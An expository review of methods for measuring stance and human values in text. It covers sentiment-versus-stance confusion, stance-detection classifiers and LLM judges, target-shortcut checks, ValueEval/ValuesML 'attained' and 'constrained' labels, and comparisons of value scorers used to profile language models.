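Political scientists have long distinguished how much a party talks about an issue (its salience) from the party's position on it. The Manifesto Project, which analyses election programmes, measures both. Its coders divide each programme into short statements and assign each one to a category. Some categories come in pairs, such as "Traditional Morality: Positive" and "Traditional Morality: Negative". If *P* and *N* are the percentages of a programme's statements in the two categories, *P* + *N* measures salience and *P* − *N* measures position.

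A party with 6% positive and 4% negative statements about traditional morality talks about it twice as much as a party with 5% positive and none negative. Its position is less favourable, however, when measured as the positive percentage minus the negative, *P* − *N* (2 compared with 5). This difference still depends partly on salience, because doubling both percentages doubles it. Dividing by the total, (*P* − *N*)/(*P* + *N*), removes this effect and gives 0.2 and 1. But a party with a single positive statement and no negative ones also scores 1.

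Some categories have no opposite. The scheme has no category for opposing environmental protection, for example. It grew out of a theory that parties compete mainly by stressing different issues, not by taking opposite sides on the same ones. Where that is true, how much a party talks about an issue is a fair substitute for how much it supports it. This substitute works for a clean environment, which few parties openly oppose, but it would be risky for obedience.

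### Positive tone is not support

Sentiment analysis, an older and more common technique, measures whether the language of a text is positive or negative. It needs no target, and people often use it as a quick way to infer opinion. But people often show that they care about something by complaining about whatever threatens it, so negative language can accompany support. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) gives the example "The policy is harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supports the policy.

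In *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016) made it possible to measure the difference between a tweet's stance and its tone. They collected 4,163 tweets and had people label each one for stance towards one of five targets, including atheism, Hillary Clinton and the legalisation of abortion. In a separate round, people who saw only the tweet labelled its tone.

Mohammad and colleagues had both sets of labels, so they could calculate how well a perfect sentiment classifier would predict stance. For each target, they treated positive tweets as either support or opposition, whichever worked better. Averaged over the five targets, the F1 score for favour and against was 53.1 out of 100. That was better than always guessing the most common stance for each target, which scored 40.1, but worse than a simple classifier trained on stance, which scored 58.3.

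Many tweets express an opinion about something other than the target. A tweet calling Jeb Bush "the only sane candidate" is positive, but it counts as opposition if the target is Donald Trump. Of the tweets labelled as against their target, 27% expressed an opinion about something else. Many tweets also didn't name the target. About 67% of the tweets about legalising abortion contained none of the terms "abortion", "pro-life" and "pro-choice", so counting those terms would have missed most of them.

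The labelling rules also make "favour" broader than endorsement. Labellers who couldn't tell what the author thought could choose support if the tweet repeated someone else's support, for example in a news story or a quotation. Under that rule, "The minister said that children should obey their parents" counts as favour, so a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would attribute the minister's view to the author.

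#### What happens when tone stands in for stance

In 2022, the political scientists Bestvater and Monroe tested how much the shortcut worsens classification. They trained BERT, an early language model that researchers often adapt for classification, on tone labels and separately on stance labels. The last three columns give F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1.

| Texts | Correlation of tone and stance | Trained and tested on tone | Trained on tone, tested on stance | Trained and tested on stance |
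|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers about Donald Trump | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Tweets about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court | 0.03 | 0.95 | Little better than chance | 0.94 |

Kavanaugh's opponents were angry about the sexual assault allegation against him, and his supporters were angry about the delay it caused. Both sides mostly wrote negative tweets, so measuring tone more accurately couldn't show which side someone was on. Conservative users were much more likely to support the nomination, but that relationship disappeared when Bestvater and Monroe used the tone classifier to measure support.

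The survey figures are less clear-cut. Bestvater and Monroe labelled the tone of each written answer by whether the question asked what made people proud or angry, and its stance by the respondent's other answers in the survey. The written answer may not contain enough information to recover either label, so even a perfect classifier would probably have got some labels wrong.

Language models are just as sensitive to what the researcher asks for. In *What is Sentiment Meant to Mean to Language Models?*, Burnham (2024) tested GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B on 2,390 tweets about politicians, using three prompts. One asked for stance, one for emotional valence (how positive or negative the emotion is) and one for "sentiment", without defining it. For all three models, the stance prompt came closest to the human stance labels and the valence prompt did worst. Burnham estimates that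 a researcher who asks for sentiment but wants stance would get the right label at most about two-thirds of the time, even if the model made no other mistakes. A researcher who asks a model how "positive" an answer is about obedience risks the same confusion between stance and emotion.

### Three ways to detect stance

A supervised classifier learns from texts that people have labelled. The simple classifier from 2016 recorded which short sequences of words and characters occurred in a tweet and learned a weight for each. Mohammad and colleagues trained it separately for each target, because the words that signal support for atheism differ from those that signal support for Clinton. *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) describes this as the basic practice in the field. With this approach, every new target needs new labels.

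Later classifiers take both the text and the target as input, joined into one sequence with a marker between them. A model such as BERT represents each word in the context of all the others, and a final layer turns the result into a probability for each label. Training raises the probability of the correct label. In principle, the classifier can learn how a text relates to a target and apply this to targets that were not in its training data.

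A second approach uses a textual entailment model, which judges whether one statement follows from another. The researcher gives the model the text and a hypothesis such as "The author supports obedience", then repeats the test with "The author opposes obedience". If the text entails neither hypothesis, the researcher labels it "neither". The model has already learned entailment from other data, so it needs no labelled examples about obedience. Naming the author in the hypothesis helps because a text reporting that a minister supports obedience doesn't entail that the author does.

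The third approach is to prompt a general language model with the text, the target and a definition of each label. The researcher can add worked examples, ask the model to reason before choosing a label, or train it further on labelled texts.

Griswold, Robbins and Pollard (2025), in *Stay Tuned*, compared lexicons with all three approaches on 626 tweets from around the 2020 US presidential election. The tweets named Joe Biden, Donald Trump or both, and two people scored the stance towards each candidate from −1 to 1. GPT-4o, without further training, produced scores that correlated at 0.78 with the human scores. The best model that wasn't a general language model, a sentiment classifier, reached 0.54 on tweets that named only Biden.

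Nearly every method, including the entailment model, did worse on the 126 tweets that named both candidates. On these tweets, scores from VADER, a sentiment lexicon, correlated at −0.10 with the human scores for Biden, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. VADER gives a tweet the same score whichever candidate the researcher asks about, so if a tweet praises Trump and attacks Biden, that score can be right for only one of them. GPT-4o did much better, and training it on 200 labelled tweets per candidate improved it further.

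### Results from 2026

Li, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *Can Decision Models Understand Stance?*, tested newer models on 3,006 English examples and on 2,584 Chinese ones, in which the model had to label the last message of a conversation. Jev is a specialised model that chooses from a fixed list of options. Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on each task, but the other models had no such training. The scores are average F1 over all three labels, out of 100.

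| Model | English texts | Chinese conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on the task | 79.9 | 60.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 |

A small trained model can match a much larger one on single texts, but the larger models did far better when the stance depended on an earlier message.

GPT-5.6 was good at telling which side an author was on but much worse at telling whether the author had taken a side at all. It mislabelled about 655 of the Chinese messages but confused favour with against in only 35 of them. In the other 620 or so, it either assigned a stance where the labellers found none or chose neutral where they found one. Jev made about 1,075 errors, of which 373 reversed the stance. The judges that Elkins and Chun tested also had trouble telling whether an author had taken a side.

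This pattern didn't hold for the English texts, where GPT-5.6 did better on neutral (82.1) than on favour (74.0) or against (78.3). "Neutral" in these datasets also covers texts that have nothing to do with the target, which may be easier to recognise than a balanced discussion of it. The test probably understates what GPT-5.6 can do, because Li and colleagues turned its reasoning off and gave it up to 100 texts at a time.

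A competition on Arabic tweets had a similar problem with neutral texts. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) ranked the systems by their average F1 for favour and against, ignoring how well they identified tweets with no clear stance. On tweets about women driving, the winner scored 0.899, but its average fell to 0.665 when "none" was included as a third label. Its F1 for "none" alone must therefore have been about 0.20 (3 × 0.665 − 2 × 0.899), though this figure is imprecise because only 34 of the 352 tweets belonged to that class.

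On two targets unrelated to the training data, electric cars and a three-term school year, the best system scored 0.940 for favour and against, which implies about 0.76 for "none". Albalawi and colleagues suggest that the topic of women driving was harder partly because people wrote sarcastically or supported it only under certain conditions. Conditional support is common with values too, as when someone favours obedience to parents only if the parents are fair.

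### Letting the model find the target

A researcher who doesn't know in advance which values a text concerns can ask a language model to name the target as well as the stance. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) prompts models first for the topic of the text, in at most five words, and then for the text's stance towards it.

Togay, Kunneman and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction*, used a fixed list of 138 political targets. Pairs of trained annotators read 1,084 posts from a Reddit forum known for careful political discussion. The two annotators in a pair chose the same target for 568 posts, and also the same stance for 385 of those (36% of all posts). An expert then checked 200 of the posts on which the annotators had agreed, to make a test set.

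OpenAI's o3 did best when given examples and a short description of each target, with an F1 of 0.76 for the target and 0.87 for the stance. These scores are for posts clear enough for two people to agree on, so they probably overstate its accuracy on the rest of the forum. When o3 chose the right target, it labelled 93% of the positive posts correctly but only 69% of the neutral ones. It also did better on concrete targets than abstract ones, choosing the right target for 90% of posts about leading politicians and 50% of those about trust and institutions. There were only 29 posts in the first group and 20 in the second, but the gap suggests that o3 may have trouble identifying values, which are more abstract still.

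Some of o3's errors came from choosing a different target from the annotators rather than from misreading the text. One person posted that they had no objection to funding social programmes, especially compared with what Republicans spent on war. The annotators recorded support for social spending, while o3 recorded opposition to the Republican Party. Both readings are reasonable, but the scoring allowed only one target.

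### One text with three targets

Values make the choice of target harder still, because people appeal to them when arguing about something else. Suppose a parent writes:

"Obedience is a good habit in children, but the school was wrong to punish Maya for refusing to inform on a friend. Loyalty matters more."

| Target | Author's stance | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The school's punishment of Maya | Against | The author calls it wrong |
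| Loyalty | Favour | It is the reason for opposing the punishment |
| Obedience | Favour | The author calls it a good habit, though less important than loyalty |

All three labels are correct. But a researcher who treats the punishment as a stand-in for obedience, because the school was enforcing obedience, will conclude that the parent opposes obedience, which the parent's first clause contradicts.

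We can infer a person's value from their stance on a policy only if we also know the reason for that stance. One parent might oppose a school punishment out of loyalty, while another opposes it because the headteacher broke the school's own rules in imposing it. A dataset that records only their stance on the punishment can't distinguish the first parent's loyalty from the second's respect for rules.

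The labels "favour" and "against" also can't show that the first parent ranks obedience below loyalty. In Schwartz's theory, the relative importance of values guides people, so the ranking may matter more than whether the parent approves of each value. If nearly every author approves of both, measuring stance towards each value separately will give nearly everyone the same score.

One solution is to make the comparison the target. The parent is against the claim "Obedience matters more than loyalty", and an author with the opposite priorities is in favour of it. This takes more work, because ten values make 45 pairs and Schwartz's 19 narrower values make 171. It may also be less accurate. All five models that Li and colleagues tested without training on the task did worse when the target was a claim rather than a noun phrase. GPT-5.6's score, for example, fell from 78.0 to 70.7.

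Labels designed for politics can make the ranking problem worse. Mohammad and colleagues allowed their labellers to infer opposition to a target from support for something else, as in the tweet about Jeb Bush. This makes sense for candidates, since only one can win. If labellers applied the same rule to values, they could read the parent's preference for loyalty as opposition to obedience, although the parent supports both.

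The wording of the target matters as well. Mohammad and colleagues point out that renaming "legalisation of abortion" as "pro-life movement" would reverse a tweet's label without changing its text. With values, a smaller change in wording can have the same effect. The parent favours "obedience" but presumably opposes "unquestioning obedience", so two studies that each used one of these targets could report opposite results from the same texts. A one-sentence definition of the target lets readers tell whether the studies measured the same thing. Such a definition would help in the same way with classifiers that add a direction to each value label, and with prompts that ask a language model to judge values.

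### Hiding or swapping the target

A program can take a target as input without using it. To test for this, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021), in *tWT–WT*, trained one version of BERT on tweets about company mergers paired with the name of the merger, and another on the tweets alone. Both had an average F1 of 0.72 on health-care mergers they hadn't trained on, close to the human level of about 0.74.

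The version without a target could do this because only 2% of the tweets had labels for more than one target. For the rest, words such as "approves" and "blocks" were usually enough to identify the stance. A model needs the target when a text takes different stances on different targets. For example, one headline in the data called a deal between Aetna and Humana probable and one between Anthem and Cigna unlikely, so it supports the first merger and refutes the second. In this dataset, support means saying that a merger will happen, not wanting it to.

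Kaushal and colleagues then changed the data so that the shortcut would fail. They added a negated version of each target, with the labels for support and refutation swapped, and paired tweets with mergers they weren't about. After retraining, the version without a target scored 0.26, barely above the 0.22 expected from random guessing. The version with the target scored 0.51. It was now using the target, but its original score of 0.72 had greatly overstated its accuracy.

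Models also lose little accuracy without the target on topics other than mergers. On the 2016 tweets, BERT was right 74% of the time with the target and 71% without it. Garg and Caragea (2024), in *Stanceformer*, found that hiding the target on four of the five 2016 topics lowered the F1 scores of two BERT-type models by only 1.2 and 1.6 points. To make the models use the target more, they increased the weight the models gave to its words, which raised the original scores by 1.1 and 1.8 points. Gains this small don't show how much the models' use of the target changed.

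Training a program without the target shows whether a dataset can be solved without it. To find out whether a trained program uses the target, a researcher has to change the target without changing the program. *Can We Identify Stance Without Target Arguments?* (2023) did this for replies to rumours on Twitter, where the target was the original tweet. When the researchers blanked out that tweet or replaced it with one about another rumour, more than 69% of the predictions stayed the same for replies that denied, questioned or merely commented on the rumour, as did 40% to 60% for supportive replies. Some predictions should stay the same, since a reply that has nothing to do with the rumour counts as a comment, but a reply that denies one rumour doesn't normally deny another.

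The opposite shortcut is to guess the stance from the topic. *Debiasing Stance Detection Models with Counterfactual Reasoning and Adversarial Bias Learning* (2022) reports that always choosing the most common stance for each target scored 67%, about as well as a BERT model. In the 2016 competition, the same strategy scored 65.2 when F1 was calculated over all targets together, and the winning team scored 67.8. This shortcut would work even better for a value that almost everyone supports. A program that answered "favour" whenever the target was fairness would be right about most texts but miss nearly every author who opposed fairness.

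For the text about Maya, the check takes four runs of the same program:

- With "obedience" as the target, the label should be favour.
- With "the school's punishment of Maya", it should change to against.
- With "recycling", it should change to neither.
- With "obedience" but no text, any confident answer is a guess from the topic.

A program that answers "favour" in the first three runs is ignoring the target. Swapping "obedience" for "loyalty" would not reveal this, because the parent supports both. The researcher therefore needs texts that take known, different stances towards at least two targets. The tweets naming both Biden and Trump come close to meeting this need, and GPT-4o's good results on them are some evidence that it uses the target.

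A model could pass this check, responding correctly to every change of target, and still label a text differently after someone rewrote it in another dialect. *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?* (2025) found that language models associate certain political stances with dialect and with the complexity of the writing. Detecting this shortcut requires changing the style while keeping the target and the opinion fixed.

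## Classifiers trained to recognise values

A classifier learns to reproduce its annotators' labels, so the question they answered limits what it can measure. If they marked only whether a value came up in a sentence, their labels don't distinguish praise of the value from criticism of it, and a larger training set won't change that. Two sets of labels for Schwartz's values, both from the ValueEval competition, show how much the annotators' instructions matter.

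### Values behind an argument

In 2023, ValueEval asked teams to detect the values behind short arguments. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023* describes the data. Each argument has a conclusion, a premise and a label for whether the premise is for or against the conclusion. It is also marked 1 or 0 for each of 20 value categories, depending on whether it draws on that category.

One conclusion in the data is that we should prohibit school prayer. The premise opposes this because students who want to pray should be free to do so if it doesn't disturb lessons. The argument is labelled 1 for tradition and for both kinds of self-direction. Its stance label, "against", refers to the ban. A program that combined the stance and value labels and recorded opposition to tradition would reverse the author's view.

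The category descriptions come close to describing endorsement. One of them covers arguments "towards following one's parents", so an argument for obeying parents should count and an argument that obedience makes children easy to abuse should not. But the labels don't mark opposition, so an attack on obedience and an argument about wind farms could both get a 0 for conformity. Researchers can therefore use the labels to help count arguments that rely on a value, but not arguments that attack it.

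### Attained and constrained

The 2024 competition used new data from the ValuesML project. For this project, 66 annotators with research experience in values read 2,648 news articles and manifesto excerpts in nine languages, 74,231 sentences in all (Scharfbillig, Reitis‑Münstermann and colleagues, 2026, *ValuesML*). They highlighted passages that expressed a value, identified the value from Schwartz's list of 19, and marked it as attained, constrained or undecided. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* defines a value as attained if what the sentence describes helps to fulfil it, and as constrained if what the sentence describes thwarts it.

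The project team considered marking whether a text framed a value positively or negatively, which would have been closer to stance. They dropped the idea after a pilot because they found the distinction between attained and constrained values more informative. They compare this distinction to the virtues and vices of moral foundations theory. Like the virtue and vice word lists, the distinction doesn't show what a text's author thinks of the value.

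The labels don't record whose value a sentence expresses, either. One of the examples the team used to compare languages was a sentence that called President Erdoğan's closeness to Vladimir Putin part of his game. Greek annotators had labelled it as expressing power, but if the sentence shows anyone valuing power, it is Erdoğan rather than the writer.

Even with training, the annotators often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.55 for the ten basic values and 0.49 for the 19 narrower ones. Both are below 0.667, a common minimum. These scores measure agreement on which value a passage expressed, not on whether that value was attained. Curators later settled the disagreements, so the final labels should be more consistent.

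| Task | Best F1 | BERT baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2023: which values an argument draws on | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 2024: which values a sentence refers to | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| 2024: whether a value is attained or constrained | 0.83 | 0.81 |

Finding the values looks much harder than telling whether they are attained, but the last row makes the systems look better than they are. It covers only values that a sentence refers to, so it leaves out errors in finding them. If F1 treats "attained" as the positive answer, as the instructions suggest, a program that always answered "attained" would score 0.67 if half the references were attained and 0.75 if 60% were.

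### Why "constrained" does not mean "opposed"

"The regime crushed free speech" describes a value being thwarted, but its author probably endorses that value. A text can describe a value as attained or thwarted, and its author can endorse or reject the value in either case, which gives four combinations.

| | Author supports free speech | Author opposes free speech |
|---|---|---|
| **Attained** | At last, people can say what they think | Sadly, any crank can now publish what he likes |
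| **Constrained** | The regime crushed free speech | The government has rightly silenced the agitators |

A researcher who treated "attained" as support and "constrained" as opposition would get two of the four sentences wrong. The mistake would also distort totals. Security was the only basic value that the ValuesML annotators marked as constrained more often than attained, so the researcher would conclude that the politicians and journalists in the data were, on balance, against security. Scharfbillig and colleagues suggest, more plausibly, that political writing often invokes security by describing threats to it.

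To recover stance, a researcher would also need to know what the author thinks of the situation. Let *a* be +1 if the situation attains the value and −1 if it constrains it, and let *e* be +1 if the author approves of the situation, −1 if the author disapproves and 0 if neither. The author's stance towards the value is then usually

stance = *a* × *e*

For "The regime crushed free speech", *a* and *e* are both −1, so their product is +1. ValuesML provides *a* but not *e*. Even with both, the formula fails when the author judges the situation for some other reason, like the parent who opposed Maya's punishment but still favoured obedience.

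When a text demands something, the values it is labelled as attaining are usually ones the writer supports. Touché labels a value as attained if the text presents it as something that "is or should be attained", so "Children should obey their parents" is labelled as attaining conformity, which the writer supports. Subtracting constrained from attained may therefore work better on manifestos, which are full of demands, than on news reports.

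### Merging the two labels into presence

Many studies avoid this problem by discarding the distinction between "attained" and "constrained" values. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) merge the two labels into one for each value, as they do in their other study of these data. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) does the same, explaining that it studies whether values are present, not stance. That is a good reason to merge the labels, but both papers call the discarded distinction "stance", which could lead readers to think that the original labels record support and opposition.

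Even detecting whether a value is present in a text is hard. Yeste and Rosso's classifier reached an F1 of 0.74 at deciding whether a sentence expressed any value. About 51% of the sentences do, so answering yes every time would score about 0.67. Their best combination of classifiers averaged an F1 of 0.33 across the 19 values, and open language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did worse.

The distinction also disappears in ready-made software. GESIS's *Human Value Classification with pyvalues* (2026), a tutorial for beginners, explains that some classifiers give separate scores for attained and constrained values, and that the sum of the two means the same as the single score from other classifiers. One suggested use is identifying the values important to a group by classifying the group's texts and comparing how often each value occurs.

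How often a classifier detects a value in a group's texts can indicate whether the group endorses it, if the group mostly writes in favour of the values it mentions. Scharfbillig and colleagues applied the winning 2024 classifier to party manifestos from 2020, and the averages mostly matched what political scientists would expect. For example, ecological parties scored highest on protecting nature and conservative parties on tradition. But nationalist and radical right-wing parties scored highest on power, and frequency alone can't show whether a party wants power for its own side or is complaining about the power of others.

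### Scoring relevance first and direction second

Some classifiers predict separately whether a value is relevant and whether it supports or opposes an action. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained one such classifier, Kaleido, on a dataset called ValuePrism. To build the dataset, they had GPT-4 list relevant values, rights and duties for 31,000 situations and label each one as supporting the action, opposing it or possibly doing either. In a check of 10% of the dataset, all three annotators accepted 91% of the items listed and 87% of the labels.

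Kaleido first predicts whether a value is relevant to a situation, then whether the value supports or opposes it. If the situation is telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, honesty opposes the lie, the friend's well-being supports it, and economic well-being is irrelevant. The examples of irrelevant values in its training data came from other situations, so to predict relevance it mostly had to learn which values fit a topic.

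Kaleido's direction describes how a value relates to an action, not what the author thinks of the value. For example, honesty opposes a lie whether the writer is proud or ashamed of telling it. As with attainment, a researcher would have to multiply the direction by the writer's attitude to the lie to estimate the writer's stance towards honesty.

*Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics* comes closer to measuring an author's stance. Its method has four steps:

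1. A language model breaks the text into "perceptions", which are short, self-contained statements that reveal what the author values.
2. A second model, ValueLlama, estimates the probability that a perception is relevant to a value. If this is 0.5 or less, the value counts as unmeasured.
3. ValueLlama classifies the perception as supporting the value, opposing it or neither. For support or opposition, the score is the probability of support minus the probability of opposition. Otherwise the value again counts as unmeasured.
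4. The researcher averages the measured scores for each value.

Suppose a blogger writes, "Father expected us to obey without question. I won't raise my own children that way." The first step might produce the perception "I refuse to demand unquestioning obedience from my children." If ValueLlama gave this a 5% probability of support and 90% of opposition, the score would be 0.05 − 0.90 = −0.85. But if the first step returned "Father expected us to obey", the blogger could get a positive score for the father's view. The method therefore depends on its first step correctly identifying whose view a sentence states. In one such case in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, a value dictionary counted "friendly" and "goal" in a blog post where both words described the writer's deskmate, but the method did not.

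ValueLlama judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and direction 91.5% on 200 items from psychological questionnaires. Since 146 of the items supported their value, always answering "support" would have scored 73% on direction. Questionnaire items are also unusually clear, with little of the quotation, reporting and irony found in ordinary text.

The method's scores for 791 blogs were almost unrelated to the dictionary's, with correlations of 0.04 to 0.09 across Schwartz's four broad groups of values. Correlations this small mean that the two methods can't both be good measures of the same thing, although the paper counts them as support because they have the expected sign.

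ValueLlama also often disagrees with other models about which value a text expresses. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) had ValueLlama and GPT-4.1 mini each choose the main value in 43,165 short Russian texts. The models agreed on 34% of the texts overall and 27% of those that ValueLlama labelled as conformity. Some of the disagreement arose because only GPT-4.1 mini could answer "none".

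The final test set contained 1,000 texts on which the two models agreed. Twenty other models matched the agreed value 68% of the time. They labelled 16.5% of conformity texts as security, but only 1.9% of security texts as conformity. A model that writes about obeying rules could therefore get a higher score for security, even if the scorer gets every direction right.

### Five scorers read the same answers

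Several of these scorers can be used to profile a language model. In STONIC, published in August 2026, Chetvergov and colleagues tested how much the choice of scorer matters. They collected free-form answers to 5,144 situations from 35 model configurations, most of which produced usable text, and scored the answers in five ways.

Two of the five scorers are signed. One applies ValueLlama to the extracted perceptions. The other comes from *Value FULCRA* (2023), a dataset that labels each language model response with −1, 0 or 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values. The remaining three use DeBERTa, a BERT-type model, trained on ValueEval labels to detect whether a value is present. They differ in what DeBERTa was given as input: the extracted perceptions, the answer one sentence at a time, or the whole answer at once.

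| Scorer | Type | Answers with any nonzero score | Answers with a score of at least 0.5 | Active values per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueLlama on perceptions | Signed | 53.1% | 50.9% | 0.97 |
| DeBERTa on perceptions | Presence | 96.3% | 23.2% | 0.24 |
| DeBERTa on sentences | Presence | 97.1% | 29.9% | 0.31 |
| DeBERTa on whole answers | Presence | 97.1% | 62.9% | 0.78 |
| FULCRA | Signed | 97.1% | 97.0% | 3.50 |

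The gap between 53% and 97% mostly reflects how the scorers produce their numbers. DeBERTa gives every value a probability, which is rarely exactly zero, while the ValueLlama pipeline discards any value that fails its tests for relevance and direction. With a cutoff of 0.5, ValueLlama finds a value in more answers than two of the three presence classifiers do. FULCRA's scores are signed, yet it still gives 97% of answers a nonzero score, so the gap is not the share of answers that discuss a value without endorsing it.

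#### Agreement on single answers

The choice of classifier affected the results more than the choice between extracted perceptions and sentences as input. When ValueLlama and DeBERTa scored the same perceptions, they gave the same leading value for only 29.5% of answers, and the rank correlation between their scores was 0.29. When DeBERTa scored both perceptions and sentences, the leading value was the same for 58.8% of answers, and the correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.84.

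Three people also labelled 200 of the answers, marking each of the ten values as absent, supported, opposed or mentioned without a clear direction. Their agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement among more than two annotators) of 0.415 for whether a value was present and 0.403 for all four labels.

Before correction for chance, two annotators agreed on presence 73.8% of the time and on the full label 71.8% of the time. In only about 2% of comparisons, then, did both see a value but disagree about its direction. The kappa figures imply that both saw the value in about 21% of comparisons, so they agreed on direction roughly nine times in ten when they both thought the value was there. Most of their disagreement was about whether it was there at all. (Agreement on direction may have been easy if the answers mostly supported the values they raised.)

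Chetvergov and colleagues compared three of the scorers with the majority's view of which values were present. FULCRA had an AUC of 0.89, but only on the 91 answers for which they had its scores. On all 200 answers, DeBERTa on perceptions had an AUC of 0.78 and ValueLlama had 0.59, not far above chance. This comparison doesn't show whether the signed scorers got the direction right, though detecting direction is the main reason for using them.

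FULCRA's good result is surprising, because it finds several values in nearly every answer and its two highest scores are almost always nearly tied, which makes it poor at identifying the main value. But the annotators' kappa and agreement rate imply that they marked about 3.4 values per answer, close to FULCRA's average of 3.5. FULCRA may therefore be closer to human judgement than the more selective scorers are on how many values an answer touches.

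#### What a zero means

ValueLlama gave 46.9% of the answers a zero for every value. Some of these zeros are probably correct, because an answer may mention no value or discuss one neutrally, but others are misses. Chetvergov and colleagues examined eight answers that received only zeros from ValueLlama but a strong score from DeBERTa. All eight contained an explicit statement about a value. For example, ValueLlama missed explicit appeals to environmental responsibility, which DeBERTa often classified as universalism. The researchers chose these answers because the two classifiers disagreed, so they don't show how common misses are.

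Chetvergov and colleagues partly defend ValueLlama's low agreement with the annotators by noting that it wasn't trained to detect every value a text mentions. This explains a score of zero for a value that an answer mentions without taking a side, but not for one that the answer clearly supports or opposes.

The signed scores can still add information that presence alone does not give. The table shows how often ValueLlama detected four of the values and, when it did, how favourable the answers were to them on a scale from −1 to 1.

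| Value | Detected | Average direction when detected | Rank by detection | Rank by signed average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 28.5% | +0.30 | 1 | 5 |
| Conformity | 17.0% | +0.81 | 3 | 3 |
| Benevolence | 16.1% | +0.89 | 5 | 1 |
| Power | 6.8% | −0.03 | 9 | 10 |

Self-direction and benevolence swap places, a kind of reversal that counting references can produce. It is unclear how far to trust this ranking, because universalism came ninth out of ten by ValueLlama's signed average but first when DeBERTa classified the same perceptions.

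#### Why the model rankings agreed anyway

Despite this disagreement, the five scorers ranked the models in nearly the same order. The other four rankings each had a correlation of at least 0.97 with the one based on ValueLlama. Chetvergov and colleagues say that this agreement cannot validate the labels, because of how they calculated the ranking. It therefore doesn't show that errors on single answers cancel out in the averages.

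The ranking doesn't order models by how much they favour any value. It orders 17 configurations by how consistent they are across rating responses, choosing between them and writing freely. Each model's score is

100 × √(*B* × *V*)

where *B* measures how well its ratings predict its choices. *B* comes directly from the model's behaviour, so it is the same whichever scorer the researcher uses. *V* is the average of *q* × (1 + *c*)/2 over the comparisons, where *q* is the share of situations with usable value profiles and *c* is the cosine similarity between the profiles from two of the three tasks.

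If a scorer assigned values at random, *c* would be around zero for every model and *V* would be about half the average *q*. The ranking would then depend only on *B* and *q*. Two such scorers with similar coverage could therefore produce nearly identical rankings.

The value profiles, averaged over each model's answers, agreed much less. The median rank correlation between ValueLlama's and DeBERTa's profiles of a model, based on the same perceptions, was 0.39, and the two profiles had the same top value for only 18% of the models.

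## Language models as judges of values

Language models used as judges and trained classifiers both measure whatever people set them up to measure, but a judge is much easier to change. A researcher can make it detect something new by editing a paragraph of instructions, while annotators would have to relabel 74,231 sentences to do the same for a ValuesML classifier.

The prompt usually contains the text, a list of values with definitions, a question about them and a format for the answer. The judge often writes a few sentences of reasoning before giving its labels. A program then collects the labels.

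### What the question asks for

Suppose a teenager asks a chatbot for advice, and it replies, "Your parents expect you to obey them. But you will have to live with this choice, so make it yourself." The table shows the answers a judge should give if it takes each question literally.

| Question | Obedience | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply refer to this value? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the reply express this value? | Unclear | Yes |
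| Does the reply appeal to this value? | No | Yes |
| Does the reply support this value, oppose it or take no side? | Opposes it, at least in this case | Supports it |

Many prompts use the word "express", which can mean either holding a value or just putting it into words. The researcher may never find out which meaning the judge applied. "Appeal to" is clearer, because a text appeals to a value by using it as a reason. But a question about appeals, like the ValueEval labels, has no answer for a text that opposes a value.

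A finer scale doesn't fix this if it starts at zero. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, compared human debates on 60 topics with debates that AI systems generated on the same topics. Their judge gave each argument a score from 0 to 1 for each of Schwartz's ten values. They averaged the scores over several runs and divided by the total, so that the share of value *v* in argument *a* is

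*p*(*v* | *a*) = *s*ᵥ(*a*) / [*s*₁(*a*) + … + *s*₁₀(*a*)]

A debater might argue that teaching children to obey makes them easy to abuse. If the judge gives 0.8 to security and 0.4 to conformity because the argument is about obedience, conformity gets a third of the total, even though the debater is attacking it. If the judge gives conformity 0, the scores don't record the attack. Dividing by the total also hides how strong an appeal is, since an argument that scores 0.1 on conformity and 0 on everything else gets a share of 1 for conformity.

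These scores suit the debate study, which examined how many values a debate draws on and how they are spread out. The AI debates drew on at least as many values as the human ones and spread them more widely within each speech. Li and colleagues explicitly decline to infer a model's beliefs from its appeals, which is sensible because each debater argues for an assigned side.

### Values in the Wild

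*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used language models as judges to study real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, starting from a random sample of 700,000 from one week in February 2025. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, removed conversations that mostly called for facts, such as whether a line of code was valid. That left 308,210 conversations, or 44%, in which Claude had to make subjective judgments.

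A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then read each conversation and listed the values that the assistant expressed or demonstrated, using one to four words for each. The prompt told it to look for four things:

- places where the assistant endorses the user's values and helps the user achieve them
- values that the assistant promotes through its own choices and framing, especially where it has discretion
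- considerations that the assistant adds to those the user raised
- values implied by the way it reframes or redirects a request

The judge had no fixed list and produced 3,307 different labels for the assistant's values. The most common were helpfulness (in 23.4% of conversations), professionalism (22.9%), transparency (17.4%), clarity (16.6%) and thoroughness (14.3%). Most of these describe how to do a job well. They count as values because Huang and colleagues define a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question.

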